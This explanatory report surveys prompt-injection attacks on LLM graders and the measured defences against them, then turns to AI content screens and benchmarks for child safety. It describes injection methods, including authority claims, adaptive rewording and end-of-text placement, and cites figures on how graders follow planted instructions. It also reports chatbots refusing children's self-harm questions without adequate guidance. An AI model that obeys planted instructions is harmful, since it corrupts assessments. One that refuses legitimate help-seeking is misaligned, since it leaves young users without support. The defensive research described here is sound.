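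A detector is a separate model that checks the text for instructions before the grader sees it. Detectors work much better on instructions that resemble ones they have already processed. Li and colleagues found that a detector called OSS-Guard caught 96% of planted texts in a familiar style, but only 7% of those that another model had refined by trial and error and 3% of those that imitated graded examples. PIGuard, which was trained specifically to detect embedded instructions, caught 94%, 88% and 78% of the same three groups. A second detector can check the grader's written explanation, because some explanations state that the grader is following an updated instruction. Detectors can also flag honest work, such as a computer-science essay that quotes an embedded instruction to explain how it works.

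Developers can instead train the grader to ignore instructions in the text it grades. Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Enemy*, trained four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to list every instruction in their input and decide whether each one conflicts with the developer's prompt before responding. The trained models resisted 91% to 98% of planted instructions on average, depending on the type, and the team reports no loss of quality on ordinary tasks. The team ran these tests on its own method, and the tests did not involve grading. A request for a higher mark may be harder to reject than a request to reveal a password, because the developer has asked the model to give marks.

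Restricting the output to fixed labels limits what a planted instruction can do. If software accepts only "pass", "fail" or "refer to a person", the instruction can't put a link into a summary or produce a flattering review. It can still produce a "pass", which is usually what whoever planted it wants. The restriction can reduce accuracy or stability if it stops the model from reasoning first. In the earlier test of small Qwen models, forcing a verdict at the first token made position bias much worse. A safer design lets the grader write its reasons first in a separate field, where a detector can also check them, and acts only on the label.

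Finally, the team can send suspicious cases to a person, so that a detector's false alarm causes a delay and some extra work instead of automatically failing an honest writer. Judging by its published precision, PIGuard wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest student answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers contained an instruction of the kind it catches 88% of the time, it would flag 88 of them and about 40 honest answers. The reviewer needs to see the extracted text as well as the page, since a hidden instruction appears only in the text.

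Sending flagged answers to a person helps only if the detector catches the planted instructions and the person grades the answer correctly. Li and colleagues calculate that PIGuard lowered the average attack success rate to between 6% and 21%, depending on the grader, but they assume that every flagged answer gets the score it would have had without the planted text. Answers can also be referred to a person when several graders disagree. Al Masoud and colleagues report that committees of seven different models reduced attack success rates to as low as 10% to 19%, compared with 32% to 67% for individual defences.

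### Long documents

Many defences have worked in tests on texts of a few hundred tokens or fewer, but a research paper can have more than 10,000. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested defences on four kinds of long document: research papers to review, CVs to screen, code changes to approve and email threads to summarise. They used GPT-5 to write 100 synthetic documents of each kind, section by section to keep them coherent. They also added real documents for each task, including 100 papers that ICLR had rejected in 2024.

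An attack on a paper review counted as successful if the model rated the paper 8 or 9 out of 9. Without planted text, Llama 3.1 8B gave 3% of the synthetic papers a rating that high. A simple attack that combined several well-known tricks raised that share to 100%, and so did a plain request for a high score. The combined attack also succeeded on all papers with Qwen3-8B, but on 56% with GPT-4o and 60% with GPT-4.1. Because the test used 100 papers, a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 96%.

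Newer models were still vulnerable to planted text that claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a conference organiser. Averaged over the four tasks, this text produced the intended outcome 61% of the time with GPT-5.6 and 98% with Qwen3.5-9B. Without it, the same outcomes occurred 8% and 10% of the time.

Liu and colleagues gave the defended models only the abstract of each paper, then the abstract with two sections, then the whole paper, to isolate the effect of length. The planted text in this comparison was the claim of authority. PromptLocate is a defence that finds planted text and removes it. Meta SecAlign 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to ignore instructions in data.

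| Defence | Abstract | Abstract and two sections | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| Tags around the paper | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| PromptLocate | 13% | 19% | 56% |
| Meta SecAlign 8B | 0% | 2% | 100% |

The last column comes from the benchmark's separate results for synthetic papers. The benchmark's length comparison gives lower figures for full papers, including 78% for Meta SecAlign and 45% for PromptLocate, but every figure in that row equals the average over all four tasks, so the row probably doesn't describe papers alone. By either set of figures, a defence that seemed almost perfect on abstracts failed on most full documents.

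Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text may dilute whatever signal the defence relies on, or may change the relative positions of the real and planted instructions. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They also tested only the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, and the 70-billion-parameter version may do better. Another drawback of the training is that the defended model gave top ratings to 15% of the papers with no planted text, compared with 3% for the original.

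Most detectors failed on long documents, either by flagging clean texts or by missing planted instructions. DataSentinel flagged every synthetic paper, clean or not, and a DeBERTa-based detector flagged none. PIShield was more useful than the paper's broad criticism of detectors suggests. It raised no false alarms on any of the eight sets of documents, though it missed 34% of planted instructions in synthetic papers, 13% in code and 85% in emails. A detector like that can safely send the texts it flags to a person for review, but a text it doesn't flag may still contain an instruction.

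Splitting a document into short pieces makes an embedded instruction easier to find but gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one piece in about a third of 40-piece documents that contain no instruction (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33).

### Other tasks and persistent writers

A defence that works on one task may also fail on another of similar length. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences on 13 sets of tasks, including answering questions, summarising reports and completing code. The planted instructions were to add a phishing link or an advertisement, or to claim falsely that the user had lost access or that the system had failed. None of the tasks was grading, so the exact rates don't apply to graders, but the differences between tasks are relevant.

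PIGuard reduced the success rate of a direct instruction from 86% to 15% on short questions about a passage, but only from 85% to 80% on summaries of government reports. Defenses also lowered performance more on some tasks than on others. SecAlign++, another model trained to resist planted instructions, scored 0.84 on the short questions and 0.22 on code completion, compared with 1.00 and 0.61 for the undefended model. A team that tested only on short questions would have greatly underestimated the loss on code completion.

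Geng and colleagues also simulated a writer who keeps trying, using software that rewrote each planted instruction in several ways and, if none worked, revised it according to how the defence had responded. The table compares this adaptive test with two fixed ones: a direct instruction in PIArena, and the older benchmark Open-Prompt-Injection. Ordinary performance is an average of several kinds of score, measured without planted text.

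| Defence | Ordinary performance | Success, older benchmark | Success, direct instruction | Success, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 44% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer (removes suspect text) | 0.74 | 4% | 11% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ (trained model) | 0.58 | 1% | 4% | 21% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0.72 | 0% | 27% | 79% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 0.66 | 0% | 30% | 92% |
| Attention Tracker (detector) | 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

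All five defences look excellent on the older benchmark, but in the adaptive test only SecAlign++ and Attention Tracker kept the attack success rate below 50%. Attention Tracker did so by rejecting most harmless material too. A language model decided whether each attack had succeeded, which could introduce errors, but the team checked 100 of its decisions by hand and found 98 correct.

These defences have little to detect when the planted text contains false information but no instruction. In a test that planted false answers to factual questions, the false answer appeared in 81% of responses without a defence, 81% with PIGuard and 58% with SecAlign++. A grader has the same problem with false claims of quality, which it can reject only by checking whether they are true.

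### The prompt template

The wording and layout of the grading prompt can matter as much as an added defence. Al Masoud and colleagues report in their 2026 review of grader security that the choice of template alone shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The figure comes from *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, which tested four small open models with three widely used templates. The models compared a reference translation with one that contained planted text. The table shows how often the models failed to choose the reference, averaged over three types of attack.

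| Grader | Plain template | Arena-Hard template | Google Vertex template |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11% | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 15% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 62% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 1% | 43% |

The largest difference in failure rates, almost 42 points, is between two templates for Llama. The Arena-Hard template, which asks the grader to write its own answer first, was the safest for Llama but the worst for Mistral, so no template was best for every model. These failure rates also include ordinary mistakes, because the study did not subtract how often the grader rejected the reference under each template when there was no planted text. Some of the 42 points may therefore come from differences in ordinary accuracy.

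The researchers then searched for a better template, using only OpenChat, one attack and Chinese-to-English translation. The resulting template has the grader write its own translation, compare both answers with it and explain its preference. It cut Mistral's failure rate to 17.5% and Qwen's to 3.6%, although the search had used neither model. OpenChat's rate was 6.1%, worse than with two of the three standard templates. A team can't assume that a template tuned on one attack will work best against others, even for the same model.

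### What a claim of robustness should state

Evaluators often test a grader with a fixed list of planted instructions. This helps detect changes between two versions of the grader, but it tends to overstate safety. Once a list is public, developers can train models and detectors on it, so a good result may show only that the defence recognises those examples. Real writers can also keep rewording their instructions, as the adaptive test in PIArena did.

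Averaging the success rate over the list of instructions also hides part of the risk. Suppose each of ten instructions changes the verdict on a different 2% of texts. The average success rate is 2%, but 20% of texts are vulnerable to at least one of the ten. If writers can submit more than once and see the result, the second figure is closer to the real risk. An evaluator should report both figures and the number of attempts allowed.

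The people who built the defence should not choose all the tests. An outside tester can keep some instructions secret and revise others after seeing how the grader responds. Testers should also place instructions at different points in the text. In LongPIBench, a claim of authority changed the decision on 53% of code reviews when it came at the beginning and 87% when it came at the end.

Anyone who claims robustness should name the exact model version and include the full template, since changing either can undo the result. They should give the length of the texts, because success on abstracts is weak evidence of success on full papers. They should also give a separate result for each language. In the translation experiment, the language-model detector accepted 67% of harmless texts on average, but the standard deviation across the six translation directions was 30 points, so the average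 alone would hide the languages in which the detector is unusable.

A complete claim about the grader in the paired test might read: "We tested this model version and template on English essays of 500 to 1,500 words. An outside tester wrote the planted instructions and could revise each one up to ten times. Of 200 bad essays, 5 changed from fail to pass with an instruction, and 4 did so on a clean rerun without the defence. With the defence, the grader also failed 9 of 200 good essays that it had passed before." The number of texts matters because a few hundred can't rule out rare failures.

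## How language models screen content for young users

Students and researchers plant instructions in their work to get a grader to mark it generously. On a chat service, a teenager may do the same to get past the grader that screens messages.

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot about a viral challenge in which people swallow too much allergy medicine. The service first has to know or guess whether the user is under 18, because age determines which rules apply. It then sends the message and a written policy to a grader, which returns a label such as "allowed" or "dangerous". Depending on the label, software can pass the message to the chatbot, block it, show a prepared safety answer or refer the case to a person. The service can run the same check on the chatbot's reply before the user sees it.

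Any of these steps can fail while the others work. If the service mistakes the teenager for an adult, even a perfect grader will apply the wrong policy. If the grader correctly flags the message but the software only returns a refusal, a teenager whose friend has just taken the pills gets no help.

### Estimating a user's age

Children can give a false date of birth when a service asks for one. In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour as well. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) also lists the general topics the user discusses. When the model's estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the protections for under-18s. Adults misclassified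 as teenagers can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification service.

OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, and a model that is right about most people can still put many in the wrong group. Suppose 100,000 of a million accounts belong to teenagers, and the model correctly identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. Then 10,000 teenagers get the adult service, and 45,000 adults get the teenage service, where they make up a third of the users. Treating uncertain cases as under 18 means fewer teenagers get the adult service but more adults get the teenage one.

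A company that counted successful appeals would learn how often it mistakes adults for teenagers, because adults placed on the teenage service have a reason to send a selfie to prove their age. It would learn almost nothing about how many teenagers it misses, since teenagers on the adult service have no reason to complain.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI began a global rollout of ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. TechRepublic explains that an account can enter this version because of a stated age, a verified age or the model's estimate of the user's age. This version is more cautious about graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or romantic roleplay, extreme beauty standards and unhealthy dieting. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and control features such as voice and image generation, but they can't read the conversations.

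There is little public evidence of how well this works. In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's parental controls with a simulated teenager's account. It found problems with age checks, slow enforcement, exposure to risky content and purchases inside the chat. The test predates ChatGPT for Teens, so it doesn't show how the current version performs. Neither OpenAI's January announcement nor TechRepublic's report on the August rollout offers evidence that the protections reduce the harmful material teenagers see. OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction makes mistakes and that it can't guarantee a suitable reply every time, but it doesn't say how often either problem occurs.

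Outside groups can't easily supply the missing figures. Torney's *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* describes how Common Sense Media, an American group that assesses technology for families, sets up accounts for a specific age, which its staff and child-safety experts use to hold conversations with the product. A full assessment can take weeks, and the product may have changed by the time the results appear. Torney also says that the field, including Common Sense Media, has yet to settle whether a grader's "harmful" label matches what actually harms a child.

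### A policy written for teenagers

Developers who want to build their own screen can use gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that OpenAI released in October 2025, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which learn from thousands of labelled examples without receiving the policy behind the labels, and so must be retrained when the policy changes. A gpt-oss-safeguard model receives the policy together with the content, so a developer can change a rule by editing a sentence. The content can be a user's message, a chatbot's reply or a whole conversation. The model returns a verdict with its reasoning, and the developer decides how to use them.

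OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends dividing the policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and borderline examples. Early tests suggest that a policy of 400 to 600 tokens works best, although the models can handle about 10,000. The developer can ask for a single digit, the number of the broken rule, or a short record with the rule, a confidence level and a reason. The model writes the confidence level itself, as a word such as "high". Graders are often nearly certain of a verdict once they have written out their reasoning, so a developer would have to check whether verdicts marked "high" are correct more often than the rest.

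In March 2026 OpenAI published a set of policies for teenagers in this format. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six areas:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

Two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, advised on what the policies should cover and on difficult cases. Developers can use the policies to filter content as it arrives or to analyse it later.

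A list of forbidden words would not be enough to enforce the policy on dangerous activities. The policy allows an explanation of why the allergy-medicine challenge is dangerous, a news summary that leaves out details a reader could copy, and advice to call poison control. It forbids dares, praise for the challenge and instructions. The medicine's name can appear in any of these, so the grader has to judge how the name is used.

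A developer applying all six policies can put them in one prompt or run the model separately for each. OpenAI reports that each policy added to a prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy, which favours separate runs. But separate runs cost more and give the screen more chances to flag a harmless message. If each policy independently flags 1% of harmless messages, the six together flag about 6%.

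The policy goes in the system message and the content goes in the user message, but the model may still follow instructions embedded in the content. Teenagers who use the service every day can also see what gets through and try again.

### What OpenAI's tests cover

OpenAI tested both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard on three datasets. In an internal test, the models had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the gold label for every policy. Both sizes did better than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. On a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, they scored slightly higher than the other models, though their lead over Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version, was not statistically significant. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages that people sent to an open-source chatbot, they scored slightly lower than both gpt-5-thinking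 and Safety Reasoner.

The internal test is strict, so it is hard to tell from its results how well a screen would perform. A model that is right 95% of the time on each of six policies, with independent errors, would be right on all six only 74% of the time. The combined score also doesn't separate the miss rate (the share of harmful items a screen lets through) from the false alarm rate (the share of harmless items it flags). A developer needs both rates, because a missed message may hurt a child and a false alarm may block a request for help.

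None of the three tests can show how well the policies for teenagers work, because OpenAI published the results five months before the policies. The March announcement gives no error rates either. OpenAI describes the policies as a starting point and urges developers to adapt them and combine them with other safeguards. The policies don't include everything OpenAI uses internally, so good results for ChatGPT for Teens would be weak evidence of how well another company's app works with the published policies.

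OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples, and can take too much time and computing power to run on everything. In some recent product launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. To save time in areas such as self-harm, it first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, then has Safety Reasoner examine only that content.

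This arrangement can miss more harmful messages than a test of the main grader would suggest. If the fast classifier selects 98% of harmful messages and the grader catches 90% of those, the screen catches about 88% and misses 12%, while a test of the grader alone would show a 10% miss rate. In some cases OpenAI also runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait. A user may then read a harmful message before Safety Reasoner intervenes.

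Family preference could be a problem when the screen checks a chatbot's replies. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from its gpt-oss models, and Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B was unusually lenient towards faulty code by GPT-5. That leniency may not extend to unsafe replies, since judging code is a different task, but none of OpenAI's three tests settles whether it does.

### Grading a chatbot and screening its messages

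Most of the published evidence on graders and children comes from benchmarks, in which researchers put prepared questions to a chatbot, a grader scores the replies, and the average score measures how safely the chatbot behaves. A live screen handles unscripted messages, often within seconds, and acts on each one.

Grading a chatbot's replies to children can give very different results from screening them for harmful content. For *KIDBench*, a benchmark for ages 7 to 11, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, had a grader score chatbots' replies from 1 to 5 on safety and on qualities such as emotional support and suitable language. About 84% of the replies to questions about self-harm refused without giving adequate guidance. A benchmark should give such replies low scores, but a screen would let them through because they contain no harmful content.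 A screen that blocks a child's message and shows a standard refusal would even add to the number of these replies.

If a model grades every reply half a point too low, a benchmark's ranking stays the same, but the same error in a content screen may block thousands of harmless messages.

A benchmark may also leave out the screen. Torney points out that most evaluations send questions straight to the underlying model, without the classifiers, age settings and crisis messages that surround it in a product. Testing the finished app includes these, but if the app gives a good answer, the tester can't tell whether the screen worked or the chatbot never produced anything to block. Age prediction is particularly hard to test this way, because a new test account has no history on which to base a prediction.

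### Whose words, and whose verdicts

Besides KIDBench, two benchmarks cover a range of ages and risks. Xing, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 47 models on *SproutBench*, which has 1,283 prompts for ages 0 to 18. KORA, a public benchmark, covers 26 risks in three age groups (7 to 9, 10 to 12 and 13 to 17). A model plays a child and normally exchanges three messages with the chatbot, and a grader then rates the conversation as failing, adequate or exemplary. KORA's tests of finished apps record these ratings as 0, 1 or 2.

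| | KIDBench | SproutBench | KORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the child's words | Researchers, drawing on adults' public posts | Mostly GPT models | Language models |
| Grader | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen-2.5 | GPT-5.2 by default |
| Comparison for the grader's scores | Six other models | Three child psychologists | No human agreement figure with the results |
| Related models among those graded | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Several Qwen models | Several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.2 |

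None of the three uses messages that children actually sent to a chatbot. KIDBench comes closest, because its researchers started from posts in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described children's questions. They rewrote the questions in language suited to the age group, and a child psychologist and another reviewer with training in psychology found the rewritten questions realistic. For longer conversations, KIDBench used a model to play the child. Three people rated 100 of the model's questions and found 70% clearly childlike, 26% slightly off and 4% not childlike. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* acknowledges that its simulated child may not talk to AI as real children do. A screen tested on such text may do worse on slang, spelling mistakes and half-finished messages.

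The grader's verdicts need a separate check, even when the questions are realistic. For KIDBench, Arif and colleagues compared seven graders on 100 replies and chose DeepSeek-V4-Pro for its consistency, valid output and low cost, although all seven produced valid output every time. Its average score was 0.08 to 0.47 points lower than the other graders' averages. Its agreement with them, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.54 to 0.70. The researchers don't treat its strictness as evidence of accuracy, and they didn't calibrate its scores against experts' scores, so nobody knows whether it was the most accurate of the seven.

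They then trained KIDGuardLlama, a much smaller model, to reproduce DeepSeek's scores. It matched them exactly on 79.7% of items and came within one point on 96.1%. These figures measure agreement with DeepSeek and are only a rough guide to the small model's accuracy. If DeepSeek gave the right score on 80% of items and the small model matched it on 80%, the small model could be right on as few as 60%, if it differed only where DeepSeek was right, or as many as 100%, if it corrected all of DeepSeek's mistakes.

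KIDGuardLlama also supplied the rewards for training a chatbot called KIDLlama, which DeepSeek then graded. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot's high scores may partly reflect DeepSeek's preferences, so they asked three people to compare its replies to 90 questions with those of Qwen-3.6-27B, the strongest model in their tests. All three preferred KIDLlama, choosing its replies 53 to 56 times and Qwen's 27 to 37 times. This supports the chatbot, but preferring one reply to another doesn't show whether a score of 2 or 4 was right for either.

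The grader's accuracy may also differ by language. Several smaller chatbots scored much lower on KIDBench in Urdu than in English. Native speakers checked the translated questions but not the scores DeepSeek gave, so part of the drop could come from less reliable grading in Urdu.

SproutBench has the most direct check against human ratings. Three child psychologists rated some of the replies, and Xing and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 between Qwen-2.5 and the psychologists, far higher than the 0.22 between models and clinicians in the Rwandan study. But the paper doesn't give the number of replies the psychologists rated or how far they agreed with each other, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 0.78 or compare it with the agreement between psychologists.

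The paper is also inconsistent about its method. The introduction describes automatic scoring by Qwen-2.5, but a later passage attributes the scores to child psychology experts. Automatic scoring is much more likely, because 47 models answering 1,283 prompts would produce about 60,000 replies to rate on six qualities. The two sources of prompts that the paper describes account for only 883 of the 1,283. None of this shows that the kappa is wrong, but another team would struggle to repeat the measurement.

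KORA says that experts validated its scenarios, which is a check on the questions rather than the grader. Its published results for apps and models don't show how often the grader agrees with human experts. KORA's software can compare two sets of verdicts and count the changes, which helps detect an unstable grader. It also warns users when at least 95% of the grades on a behavioural measure are the same, because such a measure can't distinguish between models. Neither function can detect a grader that consistently misjudges what is safe for a child.

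### When the grader knows the contestants

Each of these benchmarks uses a grader from the same family as some of the models it grades, so family preference could affect the rankings. In KIDBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest when nothing in the question suggested a child. The grader was a larger model from the same family, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash may have deserved the score. When the prompt included the child's age, a Qwen model came first with 4.98 out of 5, ahead of DeepSeek's 4.87, so any favouritism wasn't strong enough to decide every ranking. It is also mildly reassuring that Llama 2 and Gemma models took the top three places in SproutBench under a Qwen grader.

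KORA raises the clearest question of self-preference. Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, reports that GPT-5.2 scored nearly 40 points higher than GPT-4o, and higher than the later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4. Herlin doesn't name the grader, but according to KORA's documentation, GPT-5.2 is the default, matching KORA's production grading. If the same setting produced these results, GPT-5.2 graded its own replies and scored them above those of its successors. Its replies may really have been safer, and Anthropic's models had a higher median score than OpenAI's, 75% compared with 55%. KORA's software can take the median grade from several graders, so rerunning the test with graders from other model families would be a straightforward check.

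KORA has also tested 11 consumer apps through their ordinary interfaces. It held 104 conversations with each app, four for each risk, and graded 47% of the 1,144 conversations as failing. Small samples matter more here than related graders. If an app fails half of its conversations, its failure rate has a margin of error of about ten points, and four conversations are too few to compare two apps on a single risk.

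### Harms that no policy mentions

A screen can catch only what its policy or training covers. Kong (2026) argues in *Child Safety in Generative AI* that risk evaluations need to account for harms specific to children, because most existing ones focus on general users. Ready-made screens can have a similar gap. OpenAI contrasts gpt-oss-safeguard with classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard, which come with a fixed list of harms. If cheating isn't on the list, such a classifier is unlikely to flag a request to write a child's homework, because the request contains nothing violent, sexual or hateful.

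The 32 models in KORA's tests scored poorly on academic dishonesty (16% on average), cognitive atrophy, where a child lets the AI do the thinking (14%), and emotional attachment to the AI (27%). They did best on bias and hate, which developers have worked on for years. OpenAI's six policy areas for teenagers don't include cheating or general emotional dependence, though the policy on romantic roleplay may catch some cases of dependence. After working on those policies, everyone.ai wrote a separate one about exclusive relationships and over-reliance.

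Some of these harms are hard to recognise in a single message. One app in KORA's tests told a lonely 10-year-old that it would always choose her and keep her secret. A friend might say the same, but it is dangerous for a product to encourage a child to depend on it instead of on people. Ten of the 11 apps accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without a warning. In Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old*, three larger models failed an item because they answered a child's remark about clothes by asking for more details. The smallest model passed because it responded warmly and didn't ask for private details. A screen would need a policy that prohibits such innocent-looking questions because of the user's age.

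Telling the chatbot the user's age can help with problems that blocking can't solve. In KIDBench, this raised scores by an average of 1.67 points on the five-point scale. All the models in KORA's tests improved too, by an average of 26 points out of 100. In a product, these gains depend on the service having the user's correct age, and they don't remove every weakness. KORA's scores for psychological and emotional safety rose by only 14 points. In KIDBench's five-turn conversations, the quality of replies fell at about the same rate whether or not the chatbot knew the child's age, mainly because it gave standard refusals more often and offered less emotional support.

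Advising a child to talk to an adult can also be a mistake, because that adult may be the one harming them. Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing the harm. About a quarter recommended talking to a parent or relative without any caution, and only 31% explicitly suggested an outside or uninvolved adult. A screen that alerts parents carries the same risk. OpenAI's parental controls can notify a parent when a teenager shows signs of acute distress, but that parent may be causing the distress.

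## What to show before a screen goes live for minors

Before a screen decides what teenagers can read and write, a developer should know how often it misses harmful content and how often it blocks harmless content. The vendor may not have those figures. *SITO* (2026) examines a commercial service that checks text for safety risks. The vendor's documentation described a different version of the model, tested mostly on material written under the same direction as the training data. The vendor acknowledged that none of the figures came from an outside evaluation and that it had no figure for how often the model flags harmless text. A developer who buys such a screen still has to measure both rates on text from the age groups that will use the service.

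### Rules for each age group

The first step is to write the policy, because experts can't label a message as harmful until someone has defined harm. Each age group needs its own rules. In California, operating systems and app stores will tell apps whether a user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17 or an adult, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. A service that receives these age ranges could have three sets of rules for minors. If a user asks how much alcohol is dangerous, the rules might allow a full answer for a 17-year-old, but give a 12-year-old a shorter one with advice to talk to an adult.

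The policy should also cover what young people write. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) sorts the categories of existing safety systems by whether they describe output or a user's intent. It classes NVIDIA's categories for sexual content, violence and profanity as output. WildGuard, an open safety model, has no published definition of its sexual content category. A child who writes that a relative is hurting her has broken no rule, and neither "allowed" nor "blocked" is a useful label for her message. A third label, for messages that call for help, lets the software respond with support.

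A language model may not apply the policy it receives. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models sometimes relied on general ideas of what is unsafe. For example, they blocked requests that mentioned harmful procedures when the criterion in the prompt did not call for it. A developer can test for this by running the same messages under the rules for two age groups. If the correct label differs between the groups for 200 messages but the screen changes its label on only 20, it is mostly not applying the age rules.

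### Labels from people who know children

Child development specialists can judge what a child of a given age is likely to understand. Safeguarding specialists, who protect children from abuse and neglect, can recognise warning signs that other raters would miss. Both should label the test messages independently and without seeing the screen's verdicts, as with any calibration set.

Benchmarks with weaker labels can make a screen look worse or better than it is. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier, attributes a substantial share of the classifier's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong gold labels, and concludes that the true false alarm rate is lower than the benchmark suggests. That may be right, but a wrong verdict that matches a wrong label isn't counted as an error, so correcting only the labels that disagree with a screen makes the screen look better than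 it is. Experts should also recheck a random sample of items on which the screen and the label agree.

Young people can explain slang and point out harms that adults overlook. But *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people, reports that extensive testing burdened young auditors and that some of the content disgusted them. It seems wiser to ask teenagers what an expression means than to have them rate hundreds of harmful messages.

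### Separate results for each group

A good average can hide a group of users for whom the screen barely works, so the developer should report results separately by age, language, slang, type of risk and length of conversation.

Text by adults is a poor substitute for text by minors. The same review describes classifiers for sexual risk that were trained on data from adults posing as minors and worked poorly on young people's private Instagram conversations. Using data from young people and including more of the surrounding conversation improved the results, though missing images, harmless sexual language and uncertainty about age still caused difficulty. Each language also needs its own test. *SITO* tested the commercial service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, and says no earlier results were known for such a system in Ukrainian or Surzhyk.

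The type of risk matters because screens don't cover every type. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Both raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, which flagged 32.9% of harmless items. Some of the misses involved harms outside the screens' documented coverage. General-purpose models also have gaps. OLMo-2-7B, for example, did not flag a slur-free statement that public schools should exclude disabled children. These rates are a poor guide to live traffic, where most messages are much easier to classify than the benchmark items.

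The developer should also test the screen on conversations of 1, 10 and 50 messages, with the harmful part at different points, because some harms are hard to recognise in a single message.

### How many harmful examples a test needs

Testing every group separately takes a lot of harmful examples. If a screen's true miss rate is m, the probability that it misses none of n harmful items is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

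A screen that misses 1% of harmful items has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching all 300 in a test. A screen with no misses in 300 harmful items probably has a miss rate below 1%, but the rate could easily be 0.5%. To show that the rate is probably below 0.1%, the screen has to catch about 3,000 harmful items without a miss. If it misses one of the 3,000, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about 0.16%.

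Six types of risk, three age groups and two languages make 36 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each would take 10,800 harmful items with no misses, and few teams can label that many. With 30 items in each combination, or 1,080 in total, finding no misses in a combination shows only that its miss rate is probably below 10%. That is enough to find a language or an age group in which the screen fails badly, and the team can then label more items there.

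Finding the examples is also difficult. If one message in a thousand is harmful, someone would have to read about three million randomly chosen messages to find 3,000 harmful ones. Most teams will have to combine real cases from user reports with examples that experts write, and they should report results for the two separately.

### When harmful messages are rare

Also, because harm is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the screen is accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, and that the screen misses 5% of the harmful messages and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would correctly flag 950 messages and wrongly flag 9,990, so about 91% of its flags would be wrong.

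| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or 8.7%, are correct. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, the same screen would raise 950 correct flags and 10 false ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct. Someone who saw only the 99% figure would not expect so many false flags. *SITO* describes this as a base-rate problem that researchers have long known from intrusion-detection software.

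Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half of the flags correct. Halving the miss rate would barely change that proportion, but if each message came from a different person, it would protect 25 more people per million messages.

### False alarms and young people who need help

A false alarm can do harm. Suppose a 16-year-old writes, "I used to hurt myself and I want to tell my mum. How do I start?" A screen that reacts to the first half of the message may block it, and a standard refusal could persuade her not to raise the subject again. *Safety-Flag* gives an example of such an error, a harmless statement about the writer's own life that a model flagged as unsafe.

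One in eight adolescents use chatbots for mental-health advice, according to a finding cited in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. The paper adds that some young people turn to chatbots to talk about health, relationships or being gay because they feel unable to do so in person. If a screen blocks their questions, they may not ask anyone else.

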